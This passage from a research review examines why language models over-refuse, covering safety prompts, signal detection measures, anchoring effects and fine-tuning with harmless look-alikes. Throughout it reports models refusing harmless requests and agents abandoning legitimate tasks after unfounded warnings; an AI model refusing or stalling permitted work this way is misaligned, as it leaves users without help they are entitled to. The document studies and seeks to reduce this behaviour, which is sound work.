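Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause is lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts to certain words or phrases instead of the meaning of the whole question. If "kill" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during training, a model may have learned to refuse any request containing the word, even a harmless one like "kill the lights". The researchers could not check this explanation because neither developer had published its training data.

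Some refusals fit this view well. Mistral, for instance, declined to explain how a man could make his wife explode with laughter, on the grounds that this could be dangerous. The safety prompts seem to make more words trigger a refusal. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 could explain Hitler's reasons for invading Poland, but with the prompt it refused questions that mentioned him.

Other refusals seem to come from applying too strict a standard rather than from misreading the question. With its prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games and sport, and partly refused the other. It usually recognised the context. When someone asked how to kill a character in the game Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to hurt anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". Even without the prompt, it would not help a user beat their partner at checkers.

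Shi and colleagues looked for lexical overfitting inside Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, another small chat model. They asked the models to classify sentences as safe or unsafe and estimated how much a word such as "kill" influenced the answer. Its influence was about the same in safe and unsafe sentences, and a safety prompt increased it in every layer.

This suggests that safety prompts make models pay more attention to alarming words. But even if a word has the same influence in two sentences, the rest of each sentence can still determine the answer. The models were also labelling sentences, which may not involve the same process as deciding whether to help.

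### Discriminability and response bias

A rise in refusals can mean that a model has become better at spotting harmful requests or more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a way to measure these two changes separately.

Imagine that the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability is the distance between the groups, and response bias is where the model puts the threshold. To estimate them, a tester needs two rates:

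- **H**, the hit rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.
- **FA**, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and a higher d′ means it separates them better. The criterion, c, measures response bias. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two groups, and it falls as the model becomes more inclined to refuse. Both formulas assume that the two groups' suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width.

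In an invented example, a developer adds a safety prompt to a chatbot:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 84% | 16% | 0.99 + 0.99 ≈ 2.0 | 0.0 |
| After the prompt | 93% | 31% | 1.48 + 0.50 ≈ 2.0 | −0.5 |

The chatbot refuses more harmful requests, but d′ has hardly moved. The prompt made the chatbot stricter and no more discerning.

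How much harm this does depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, the prompt blocks about one more harmful request and about 149 more harmless ones. This is the main argument for treating over-avoidance as the bigger problem, but it assumes that answering a harmful request is about as bad as refusing a harmless one. Helping with one serious crime could do more harm than annoying 149 customers, and Röttger and colleagues accept that some false refusals may be reasonable in exchange for a much safer model.

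Applying the formulas to the full refusals in their table gives different results for the two models. Llama 2's d′ was about 3.0 without the prompt and 2.9 with it, a difference well within chance, while its c fell from −0.4 to −1.1. This is close to the invented case. Mistral's c also fell, from 1.6 to 0.1, but its d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5. The 1.7 figure is imprecise because it depends on only two false alarms. Even so, the guardrail seems to have made Mistral's refusals more accurate as well as more frequent.

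### What safety prompts change inside a model

Mistral could have improved in this way without getting better at recognising harm. Perhaps it could already tell which questions were harmful, but had no instruction to refuse them. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on eight small chat models.

The researchers used 100 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair used the same verb, such as "how to construct a false story to deceive people" and "how to construct a sturdy bridge." They sampled 20 answers to each question with a safety prompt and 20 without. The table shows the results for Llama 2's original prompt.

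| Model | Harmful questions answered: no prompt → prompt | Harmless questions refused: no prompt → prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| Code Llama Instruct | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% → 12% | 0% → 2% |
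| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |

The prompt did the most damage to Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama, which needed it least because they had already gone through extensive safety training. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), such training can itself teach a model to treat harmless cues as reasons to refuse. A refusal threshold also explains the pattern, because if a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, lowering its threshold further mostly adds refusals of harmless ones.

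For the other models, the prompt seems to prevent many harmful answers while adding few refusals of harmless questions. With it, Orca 2 answered 2% of the harmful questions instead of 54%, and refused 4% of the harmless ones instead of 0%. These figures probably make the prompt look better than it is, because Zheng and colleagues had discarded any pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused.

They then plotted each model's internal state at the end of a question. Without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions fell in largely separate regions. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably move the regions further apart, but it shifted both kinds of question in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety prompts mainly make refusal more likely and do little to help the model recognise harm.

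They judged the separation largely by eye, from plots that reduce a very large internal state to two dimensions, so they could have missed a small improvement. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports the general picture. It reports that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A prompt could then change the decision without changing the model's assessment of the request.

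### Seventy-two prompts compared

Both sets of results come from older models and a handful of prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote eight types of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear ones or relying on evidence. Each type came in three levels of clarity:

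- A vague prompt only names the priority. One of the refusal prompts tells the model to put preventing harm ahead of completing the task.
- An explicit prompt says when the priority applies, for example to requests for illegal or abusive actions.
- An explicit prompt with a fallback also says what to do in other or uncertain cases, such as asking one clarifying question.

Each has three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

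The next table shows how strongly each factor was related to d′ and c. Partial eta squared, the measure used, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of variation a factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Type of prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Discriminability (d′) depended mostly on the model. The type of prompt had a much larger effect on how readily the model refused (c) than on discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than under the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.553. The results were similar when the three proprietary models were excluded, with an effect of prompt type of 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c.

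Clearer prompts also made the models stricter. The rates in the last two columns below are calculated from the formulas for a model with the average d′ and c, not measured.

| Clarity | Average d′ | Average c | Harmful refused (implied) | Harmless refused (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

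The differences in d′ could easily be due to chance, but those in c could not. However, an added instruction, rather than clarity itself, could account for the shift in c. Most of the fallbacks include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests, even in prompts whose main priority is answering or clarifying, while the vague versions of those prompts have no such instruction.

Going from a vague prompt to one with a fallback adds only about one refusal for every 80 harmless requests. That is much smaller than the jump in the invented example or the effect of Llama 2's original prompt in 2023. The study supports the claim that prompts mostly move the threshold, but it doesn't show that ordinary variations in a system prompt cause false refusals on a large scale.

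The main result had exceptions. Average d′ was 2.46 under the answering prompts, but 2.25 under the evidence prompts and 2.28 under the clarifying prompts, and these gaps are unlikely to be chance. The scoring may have contributed because it counted only outright refusals, so responding to a harmful request with a question was scored as a miss, even if the model gave no harmful help.

The same rule can hide over-avoidance. If a chatbot answers "What is a share?" by asking why the customer wants to know, it has not refused, so the false-alarm rate doesn't change. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses in the study, but Gupta and Tanwisuth do not report how many were unnecessary.

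They also used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to classify the responses without seeing the requests. When one person labelled 105 of the responses from the proprietary models, the final automated labels matched on 72. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) but poor for responses that withheld harmful help and offered a safe alternative (5 of 27). Six of those 27 were labelled as refusals.

Mistral's rise in d′ does not contradict these results, because the comparisons differ. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared one system prompt with another and excluded the no-prompt condition from this analysis. Giving an unmoderated model its first instruction to avoid harm may make its refusals more accurate, while rewording that instruction mostly makes the model more or less strict.

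### Warnings that make agents hold back

Models can also over-avoid by failing to act. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as reading files and then publishing a report. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, gave agents built on three models 51 legitimate tasks in which some of the material they read contained an unfounded warning. With their usual instructions, the agents failed between 10% and 27% of the tasks because of the warning, by Xiao's measure. When a prompt told them to put caution first, this rose to between 41% and 86%.

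The largest increase was for Gemini 3 Flash, from 9.8% to 86.3%. Yet it completed 96% of the same tasks under either prompt when the tasks contained no warning. Testing the cautious prompt on ordinary harmless tasks would therefore have missed the problem, which appeared only when the material resembled what the prompt had told the agent to look out for.

These agents may have followed their instructions correctly. The cautious prompt told them to stop and report to the user if they found any sign of a restriction, and an unfounded warning is arguably such a sign. Some of the over-avoidance may therefore come from a rule that was too broad.

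Xiao also tested whether alarming language matters in itself, by presenting the same real restriction as either a blunt warning or plain facts. In seven document tasks, all three models held back more often after the warning. The difference was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which held back every time after the warning and never after the facts. In a second setting, the difference disappeared for DeepSeek and slightly reversed for Gemini. The warnings also included an explicit instruction not to proceed, which agents given the facts had to infer, so lexical overfitting is only one possible explanation.

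### One forbidden example and its neighbours

None of these experiments forbids one specific output and then measures how the model responds to harmless requests that resemble it. Such direct tests are scarce. The feedback experiment by Stephan and colleagues comes close, but some of its rules were not prohibitions, and it measured changes in the answers rather than refusals.

Shi and colleagues came closer in one respect, because they put a specific harmful example in the prompt. They showed each model a harmful question and an answer to it, then asked a harmless question. Most of the models also had a safety prompt. One set of harmless questions came from WikiQA, a collection of factual questions, and no model refused any of these without the example. The other set was their own collection of safe questions containing harmful words.

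| Model | WikiQA refused after the example | Safe questions with harmful words: refused without → with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 45.7% → 97.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 97.0% | 57.0% → 97.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 85.5% | 45.7% → 96.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.0% | 14.3% → 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 7.3% → 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.0% | 36.0% → 33.0% |
| GPT-4 | 4.0% | 15.3% → 18.3% |

A single harmful example made the Llama models refuse almost everything, while GPT-4 barely changed. This may be evidence for the fourth view, at least in weaker models, but the example was part of the prompt, so some models may have been refusing to go along with it rather than refusing the harmless question that followed. Shi and colleagues did not test a harmless example in the same position, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the harmful content.

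Several models went from refusing no ordinary factual questions to refusing most of them, even though these questions had little in common with the harmful example. That looks more like a general tendency to refuse, or a reaction to the prompt as a whole, than like refusals spreading to similar requests.

A researcher could run a better test with the bank's rule by giving the chatbot harmless questions that share the rule's topic ("What is a share?"), share only a word with it ("How do I share my account?") or have nothing to do with it ("When does the branch open?"). The chatbot would answer each question with no rule, with a neutral mention of share advice, and with the ban. If the ban raised refusals mainly for the question about sharing an account, lexical overfitting would be the likely cause. If it raised them mainly for the question about what a share is, the chatbot would be interpreting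 the banned topic too broadly. If it raised them equally for all three, the ban would have made the chatbot stricter in general.

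## Does mentioning an option sway the answer when nothing is forbidden?

The proposed test of the bank's chatbot includes a neutral mention of share advice, because the words alone might change the answers. The same control can help decide between the first two views. If a neutral mention of "at the end of the day" makes the phrase more common, as the first view predicts, then part of the increase seen after a ban would have followed any sentence containing the phrase. If the mention has no effect, which is close to what the second view predicts, then naming a word can't be why some bans make it more likely.

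### Anchoring in people and models

Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of influence with numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 in front of the participants, who said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then gave an estimate. For the African countries question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

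Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, meaning that estimates are biased towards their starting points. They thought people begin at the number and adjust too little. The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

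An anchoring index expresses the effect as a single number:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured this index in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0, because the model gave the answer it knew. On questions about invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. In 3 to 4% of these cases, it rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave a far larger estimate. People tend to rely partly on the anchor, even when they know something about the subject.

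*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. The probabilities mostly shifted towards the anchor, but the size of the shift varied widely between models. The study used several questions and pairs of anchors because models may have memorised the famous ones.

A model's confidence seems to matter more than its accuracy. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident of a wrong answer, and follow one when they are unsure of a right answer. This partly supports the second view, because an answer that is already very likely is hard to displace.

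In these experiments, however, the mentioned answer competes with the likely one, whereas a ban on "Paris" mentions the likely answer itself. A ban on "at the end of the day" may be closer to the case where the model is unsure, because a product update has no single correct wording.

### Whether warnings or reasoning help

Warning a model about the anchor doesn't reliably remove the effect. Telling GPT-OSS-120B which psychological effect the prompt was testing slightly raised the index for invented quantities. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), one model negotiated a price with another. The buyer got a worse deal when the seller used an anchor, and warning the buyer about this tactic recovered only part of the loss.

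Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. In the negotiation study, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ resisted the anchor better when warned, and QwQ also did so without a warning. QwQ was a fairly good test of reasoning because it is based on Qwen2.5, which the study also tested. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning worked better than the other remedies it tested, though none eliminated anchoring.

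But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that letting models reason for longer did not reduce anchoring. The reasoning version was not less biased in any of the model families tested. Asking the model to restate the anchor before answering lowered the effect on all five test questions, although it raised the effect in one model, DeepSeek-V3. The result is not statistically significant, because all five questions would shift in the same direction one time in 16 even if restating did nothing. If the benefit is real, it counts against a simple version of the first view, because restating the number puts it in the context a second time.

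### When the prompt lists sample answers

Suppose a user asks for gift ideas "such as a mug or a scarf". Each list either includes a mug or doesn't, unlike a numerical estimate, which can shift partway towards a number in the prompt. To measure the effect, a tester would compare how often mugs and scarves appear with and without those examples, and how varied the other suggestions are. Few direct measurements of this kind exist.

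The closest evidence on reuse comes from classification, where a prompt shows several labelled cases and the model labels a new one. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) identified three biases in GPT-3:

- **Majority-label bias** favours the label that appears most often among the examples.
- **Recency bias** favours labels near the end of the prompt.
- **Common-token bias** favours answers that are frequent in the training data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

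Common-token bias comes from training and doesn't require the answer to appear in the prompt, so it is closer to semantic pressure and does not count as a mention effect.

Majority-label bias also appears in newer models. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models on medical images and varied how many of the examples in the prompt had a positive diagnosis. The models gave that diagnosis more often as the number of positive examples increased, and the relationship was mostly linear.

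The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, found weaker majority and recency effects in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But every model it tested favoured the first option in a list. Its recency test varied the order of the answer options and used no labelled examples, so it measured a slightly different bias from the one in the 2021 study.

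There is less evidence on how examples affect variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which product developers who saw existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. It suggests that examples could limit models' ideas in a similar way. If a list of fitness products begins with a device that tracks progress, many later ideas may also be about tracking progress. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much variety a user loses by giving examples.

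Some mentions make answers more varied. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) found that adding random concepts to the prompt produced more varied lists for requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors".

Showing a model its previous answers may also help it give new ones. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tried this, as well as paraphrasing the request and telling the model to be original, but those other two methods made little difference. The paper concludes that prompting can partly solve the problem of repetitive answers, so showing previous answers probably accounts for most of the improvement. If so, the model was avoiding answers it had just read, whereas copying alone would have led it to repeat them.

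### Information or bias

A model may be right to let a mentioned option sway its answer, because the mention can be informative. *Llama See, Llama Do* gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After reading that the primary language in Russia is Russian, it favoured "Spanish". Similarly, the user who mentions mugs and scarves has revealed roughly how much they want to spend, and a seller's opening price is a clue to what the seller might accept. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers about invented quantities may be reasonable, since the number in the prompt was the only information it had about them.

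A tester can separate information from bias by varying where the mention comes from. They could ask the same question with no number, with a number from a random generator, and with the same number from a reliable source. A sensible model's answer would move towards the number only when it came from the reliable source, so any movement towards the random number would be bias. The prompt has to state that the number is random, because the model has no other information about where it came from.

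Another way is to remove the content from the question, so that any preference the model still shows must come from its training or the rest of the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* used this method to correct GPT-3's biases. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method assumes all labels should be equally likely when the input is empty. But this can count sensible behaviour as bias. If three quarters of the examples are positive, a model that guesses "positive" for an empty input may be using the best evidence it has.

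A third option is to compare mentions that differ in relevance. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* compared a true statement about something else (such as the one about Paris before the Tokyo question) with a false statement about the question's subject ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table gives the paper's accuracy figures, averaged across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

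| Version of the three models | No statement | True statement about something else | False statement about the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.9% | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 80.3% | 76.2% | 63.0% |

Paris gives a model no reason to place Tokyo in France, so the drop after the true statement is hard to justify as a use of information. That drop was only about 4 points in the versions closest to chatbots. The 17-point drop after the false statement is more ambiguous, because a model might defer to what the user appears to believe.

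Copying may not explain even the 4 points, because adding text can disrupt an answer in other ways. The score of Gemma's instruction-trained version fell from 80.8% to 53.2% when the added text was the model's own earlier answer. Those earlier answers were mostly correct, so the drop can't have come mainly from copying a wrong answer in the prompt.

### The mention effect beside the negation effect

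To compare the two effects, an experiment needs at least the first three conditions in this table.

| Study | No mention | Neutral mention | Ban that names the output | Ban that does not name it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama See, Llama Do* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rana | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Yes | No (a request to include it) | Yes | Yes |

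None of these studies has all three, and neither does the White Bear study by Mann and colleagues, so we have to compare results from different models and tasks.

*Llama See, Llama Do* found that a neutral mention typically made a word 10 to 100 times as likely to come next. Without the mention, the word's probability was usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a mention could raise it to anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

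Even the smaller increases matter in a long draft. Suppose a phrase could start at any of 500 points, and the chances at each point are independent. Raising that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would increase the share of drafts containing the phrase from about 5% to about 39%.

Mentioning an option sways larger models too. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* reports its increases as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, mentioning an opinion multiplied the probability of each of its tokens by about 50 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 29 in the largest. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the effect of model size depends on the content. In two older model families, the largest models resisted false claims four times as well as the smallest but were twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens.

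Rana's results limit how large the mention effect could be for words that were already likely. Among the 903 prompts where the forbidden word started at 80% or more, the ban lowered its probability by an average of 90 points in successes and 19 in failures, or about 56 points overall. A neutral mention could have raised the probability of these words by at most 20 points. Unless the mention itself made the word less likely, the negation therefore lowered the probability by between 56 and 76 points, at least 3.8 times the mention effect. This supports the second view's claim that naming matters little for words the model was already likely to use.

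The evidence is less clear for unlikely words. In the 1,004 prompts where the word's initial probability was below 20%, the ban raised that probability by less than about 1 percentage point on average. This small net effect could still hide a large effect from mentioning the word.

That average also obscures 62 failures in which the probability rose by a mean of 41 points. Rana's definition of failure selects for such rises, but simply mentioning a word could raise its probability that much. If a word starts at 10% and a mention multiplies its odds by ten, its probability reaches about 53%, even if the ban itself adds nothing.

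## How training on refusals creates and reduces false refusals

Over-avoidance can occur even when the prompt forbids nothing. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 complaint that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process. A safety prompt can make such refusals more common, but a model can also learn them in training.

The clearest evidence comes from testing a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Without a system prompt, the model refused 2% of the 250 safe questions from Röttger and colleagues before the training and 74% afterwards. Few of these questions concern politics.

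The effect of instructions depends on the model. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose from 62% to about 97% on harmful requests and from 12.7% to about 68% on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rates rose by about 20 and 10 points, respectively. GPT-3.5-turbo's d′, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of request, stayed at about 1.4. Like Llama 2's original prompt, this one mostly lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's threshold for refusing.

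### How a model learns the wrong cue

Fine-tuning on refusals could easily produce the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues suspected. For example, a model can learn to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" by refusing every request that contains "kill". If no harmless request in the training data contains the word, nothing corrects this shortcut, and the model may later refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" Adding thousands of requests for recipes and poems won't help much, because a model using the shortcut already handles those correctly.

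*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this by having GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote these harmless versions to be less and less like the originals. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of the closest versions and 2% of the most distant ones. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, it refused 71% and 45%, respectively.

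The model therefore refused more often when requests resembled the training data. But the most distant versions are also vaguer ("Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment"), and the model still refused nearly half of them. Surface cues may explain the difference between 71% and 45%, and a general tendency to refuse could explain much of the rest.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread by how training changes a model's weights. If a developer trains the model to refuse a request x, the probability that it refuses another request x′ changes roughly like this:

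change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K between two requests is large when the same weight changes affect the answers to both in similar ways. The researchers estimated it for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between harmful requests and look-alikes was high throughout safety training, so each refusal the model learned also pushed it towards refusing the look-alikes. This explains why refusals of harmful requests and look-alikes rise together, but it doesn't show that shared words make K high.

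Ordinary requests were affected too. In one model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

The wording of the refusals may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides training answers into the refusal statement and the reason for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Formulaic openings, even those with no words of refusal, could also make models more sensitive to superficial cues.

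### OR-Bench and the link between two kinds of refusal

OR-Bench measures false refusals on a much larger scale than the 250 handwritten questions, using prompts that models wrote. Cui and colleagues made them as follows:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. It rewrote each one as five harmless requests that a model might still refuse. A question about killing a person could become a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The instructions ruled out easy fixes such as adding "legal" or setting the request in a story.
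3. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro voted on whether each result was safe. If they rejected one, it could still qualify if another model's answer to it proved harmless.

This produced 80,000 prompts. A harder subset contains the roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The researchers gave this subset and 600 harmful prompts to 32 models, without system prompts. They ranked the models by refusal rate on each set, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order.

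Models that differed only in their refusal threshold would produce this pattern, so response bias probably accounts for much of the variation. But a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how well models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and some models did this better than others. GPT-4-turbo and a 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, yet Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 models much safer on harmful ones. However, GPT-4-turbo had helped decide which prompts counted as harmless, which may have biased the results in its favor.

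Some of the "false" refusals may also have been correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard set. Careful models should refuse these prompts, so building the hard set from prompts that several models refused could concentrate them there.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

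If the model refuses because it has never seen a harmless use of "kill", the obvious remedy is to train it on harmless uses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compared two sets of harmless requests: about 22,000 ordinary ones and 248 look-alikes made from the harmful training requests. It combined each set with the same refusal examples. The Llama 3 model trained with the ordinary requests refused 100% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a safety test, and 96% of their harmless counterparts. Training with the look-alikes instead reduced refusals to 97% of the harmful requests and 56% of the harmless ones.

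That is a large gain in discriminability from about a hundredth of the data. But the model still refused many of those harmless requests, compared with only 10% before any of this training. Less similar look-alikes worked less well. When the researchers used the least similar ones, false refusals on a set of general questions rose from 21% to 60%, though the success rate of attacks on another test fell from 8.0% to 4.2%.

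Three methods published in 2026 use look-alikes in different ways. The d′ values in the next two tables are calculated from the published rates, with every safe response to a harmful request counted as a refusal. They are therefore rough and useful only for comparing rows within a table.

### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues teach the model to separate look-alikes from harmful requests before it learns to refuse anything:

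1. They take 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful requests, without answers.
2. They train the earlier layers so that the model's internal states are similar for requests of the same kind and different for requests of different kinds. The later layers stay fixed.
3. They then apply ordinary safety training, with 20,000 everyday examples and 1,000 refusals.

If the first stage works, K between "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" should be lower by the time training on refusals begins. For comparison, the researchers also trained some models without the first stage and others with the look-alikes added to the ordinary safety training.

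| Model and training | Safe responses to harmful requests | OR-Bench look-alikes refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary safety training | 72% | 28% | 1.2 |
| With look-alikes added | 77% | 31% | 1.2 |
| With contrastive refinement first | 81% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 95% | 66% | 1.2 |
| With look-alikes added | 95% | 47% | 1.7 |
| With contrastive refinement first | 94% | 29% | 2.1 |
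| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | 93% | 41% | 1.7 |
| With look-alikes added | 91% | 41% | 1.6 |
| With contrastive refinement first | 91% | 15% | 2.4 |

False refusals fell in all three models while safety rose or barely changed, which suggests that the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. The look-alikes used in training came from Röttger and colleagues' questions, so the OR-Bench results also show that the improvement carried over to new prompts.

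The harmful requests came from separate safety tests, though, and many may have been easy to recognise, so a model that had merely learned to answer anything ambiguous might also do well. The method also lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%.

Lu and colleagues found that adding harmless look-alikes to ordinary training helped only one of three models, whereas *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reported strong results. This may be because the look-alikes in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* were altered copies of the harmful training requests, while Lu and colleagues took their look-alikes and harmful requests from unrelated collections.

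### Self-mined hard cases

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 5,000 harmful requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions, 64 times each. They kept the 2,388 requests that sometimes but not always produced a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the half that had produced harmful answers most often, using its own safe responses as the correct answers.

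This made the model much safer but also made it refuse almost anything that looked like a disguised request. So they alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of harmless ones in the same style, each paired with a helpful answer. They also tried using a random half of the harmful requests instead of the hardest half.

| Training | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary requests refused | d′ |
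|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| Hardest half | 97.9% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 94.9% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 92.1% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |

Training on harmful data raised refusals of harmless look-alikes to 83.8%. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless requests raised them only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the harmful data.

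As Gupta and colleagues report, the mixture gave a better trade-off than training on harmful requests alone, but it did not improve discriminability over the original model. Adding the look-alikes mostly restored discriminability, so the model separated the two kinds of request about as well as the original did, but it refused more of both. In a smaller Llama model, d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.0 after training on harmful requests alone and recovered only to 1.4 with the mixture.

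### Pairs on either side of a boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model to refuse political propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. Their method is a form of self-distillation, meaning that the model learns from its own answers:

1. They instruct the model to refuse harmful political requests, and keep the answers that another model classifies as refusals. One attempt left 19.9% of requests without a usable refusal, but retrying with firmer instructions cut this to 0.2%.
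2. They write pairs of requests on the same subject. One asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the 2020 refugee policy, and its partner asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the refusals, and penalise it for changing how it would originally have answered about 5,000 of the harmless requests from the pairs.

On 1,539 new pairs, adding the harmless requests cut false refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. It became more permissive, but its d′ also rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so a lower threshold for answering can't explain the whole improvement.

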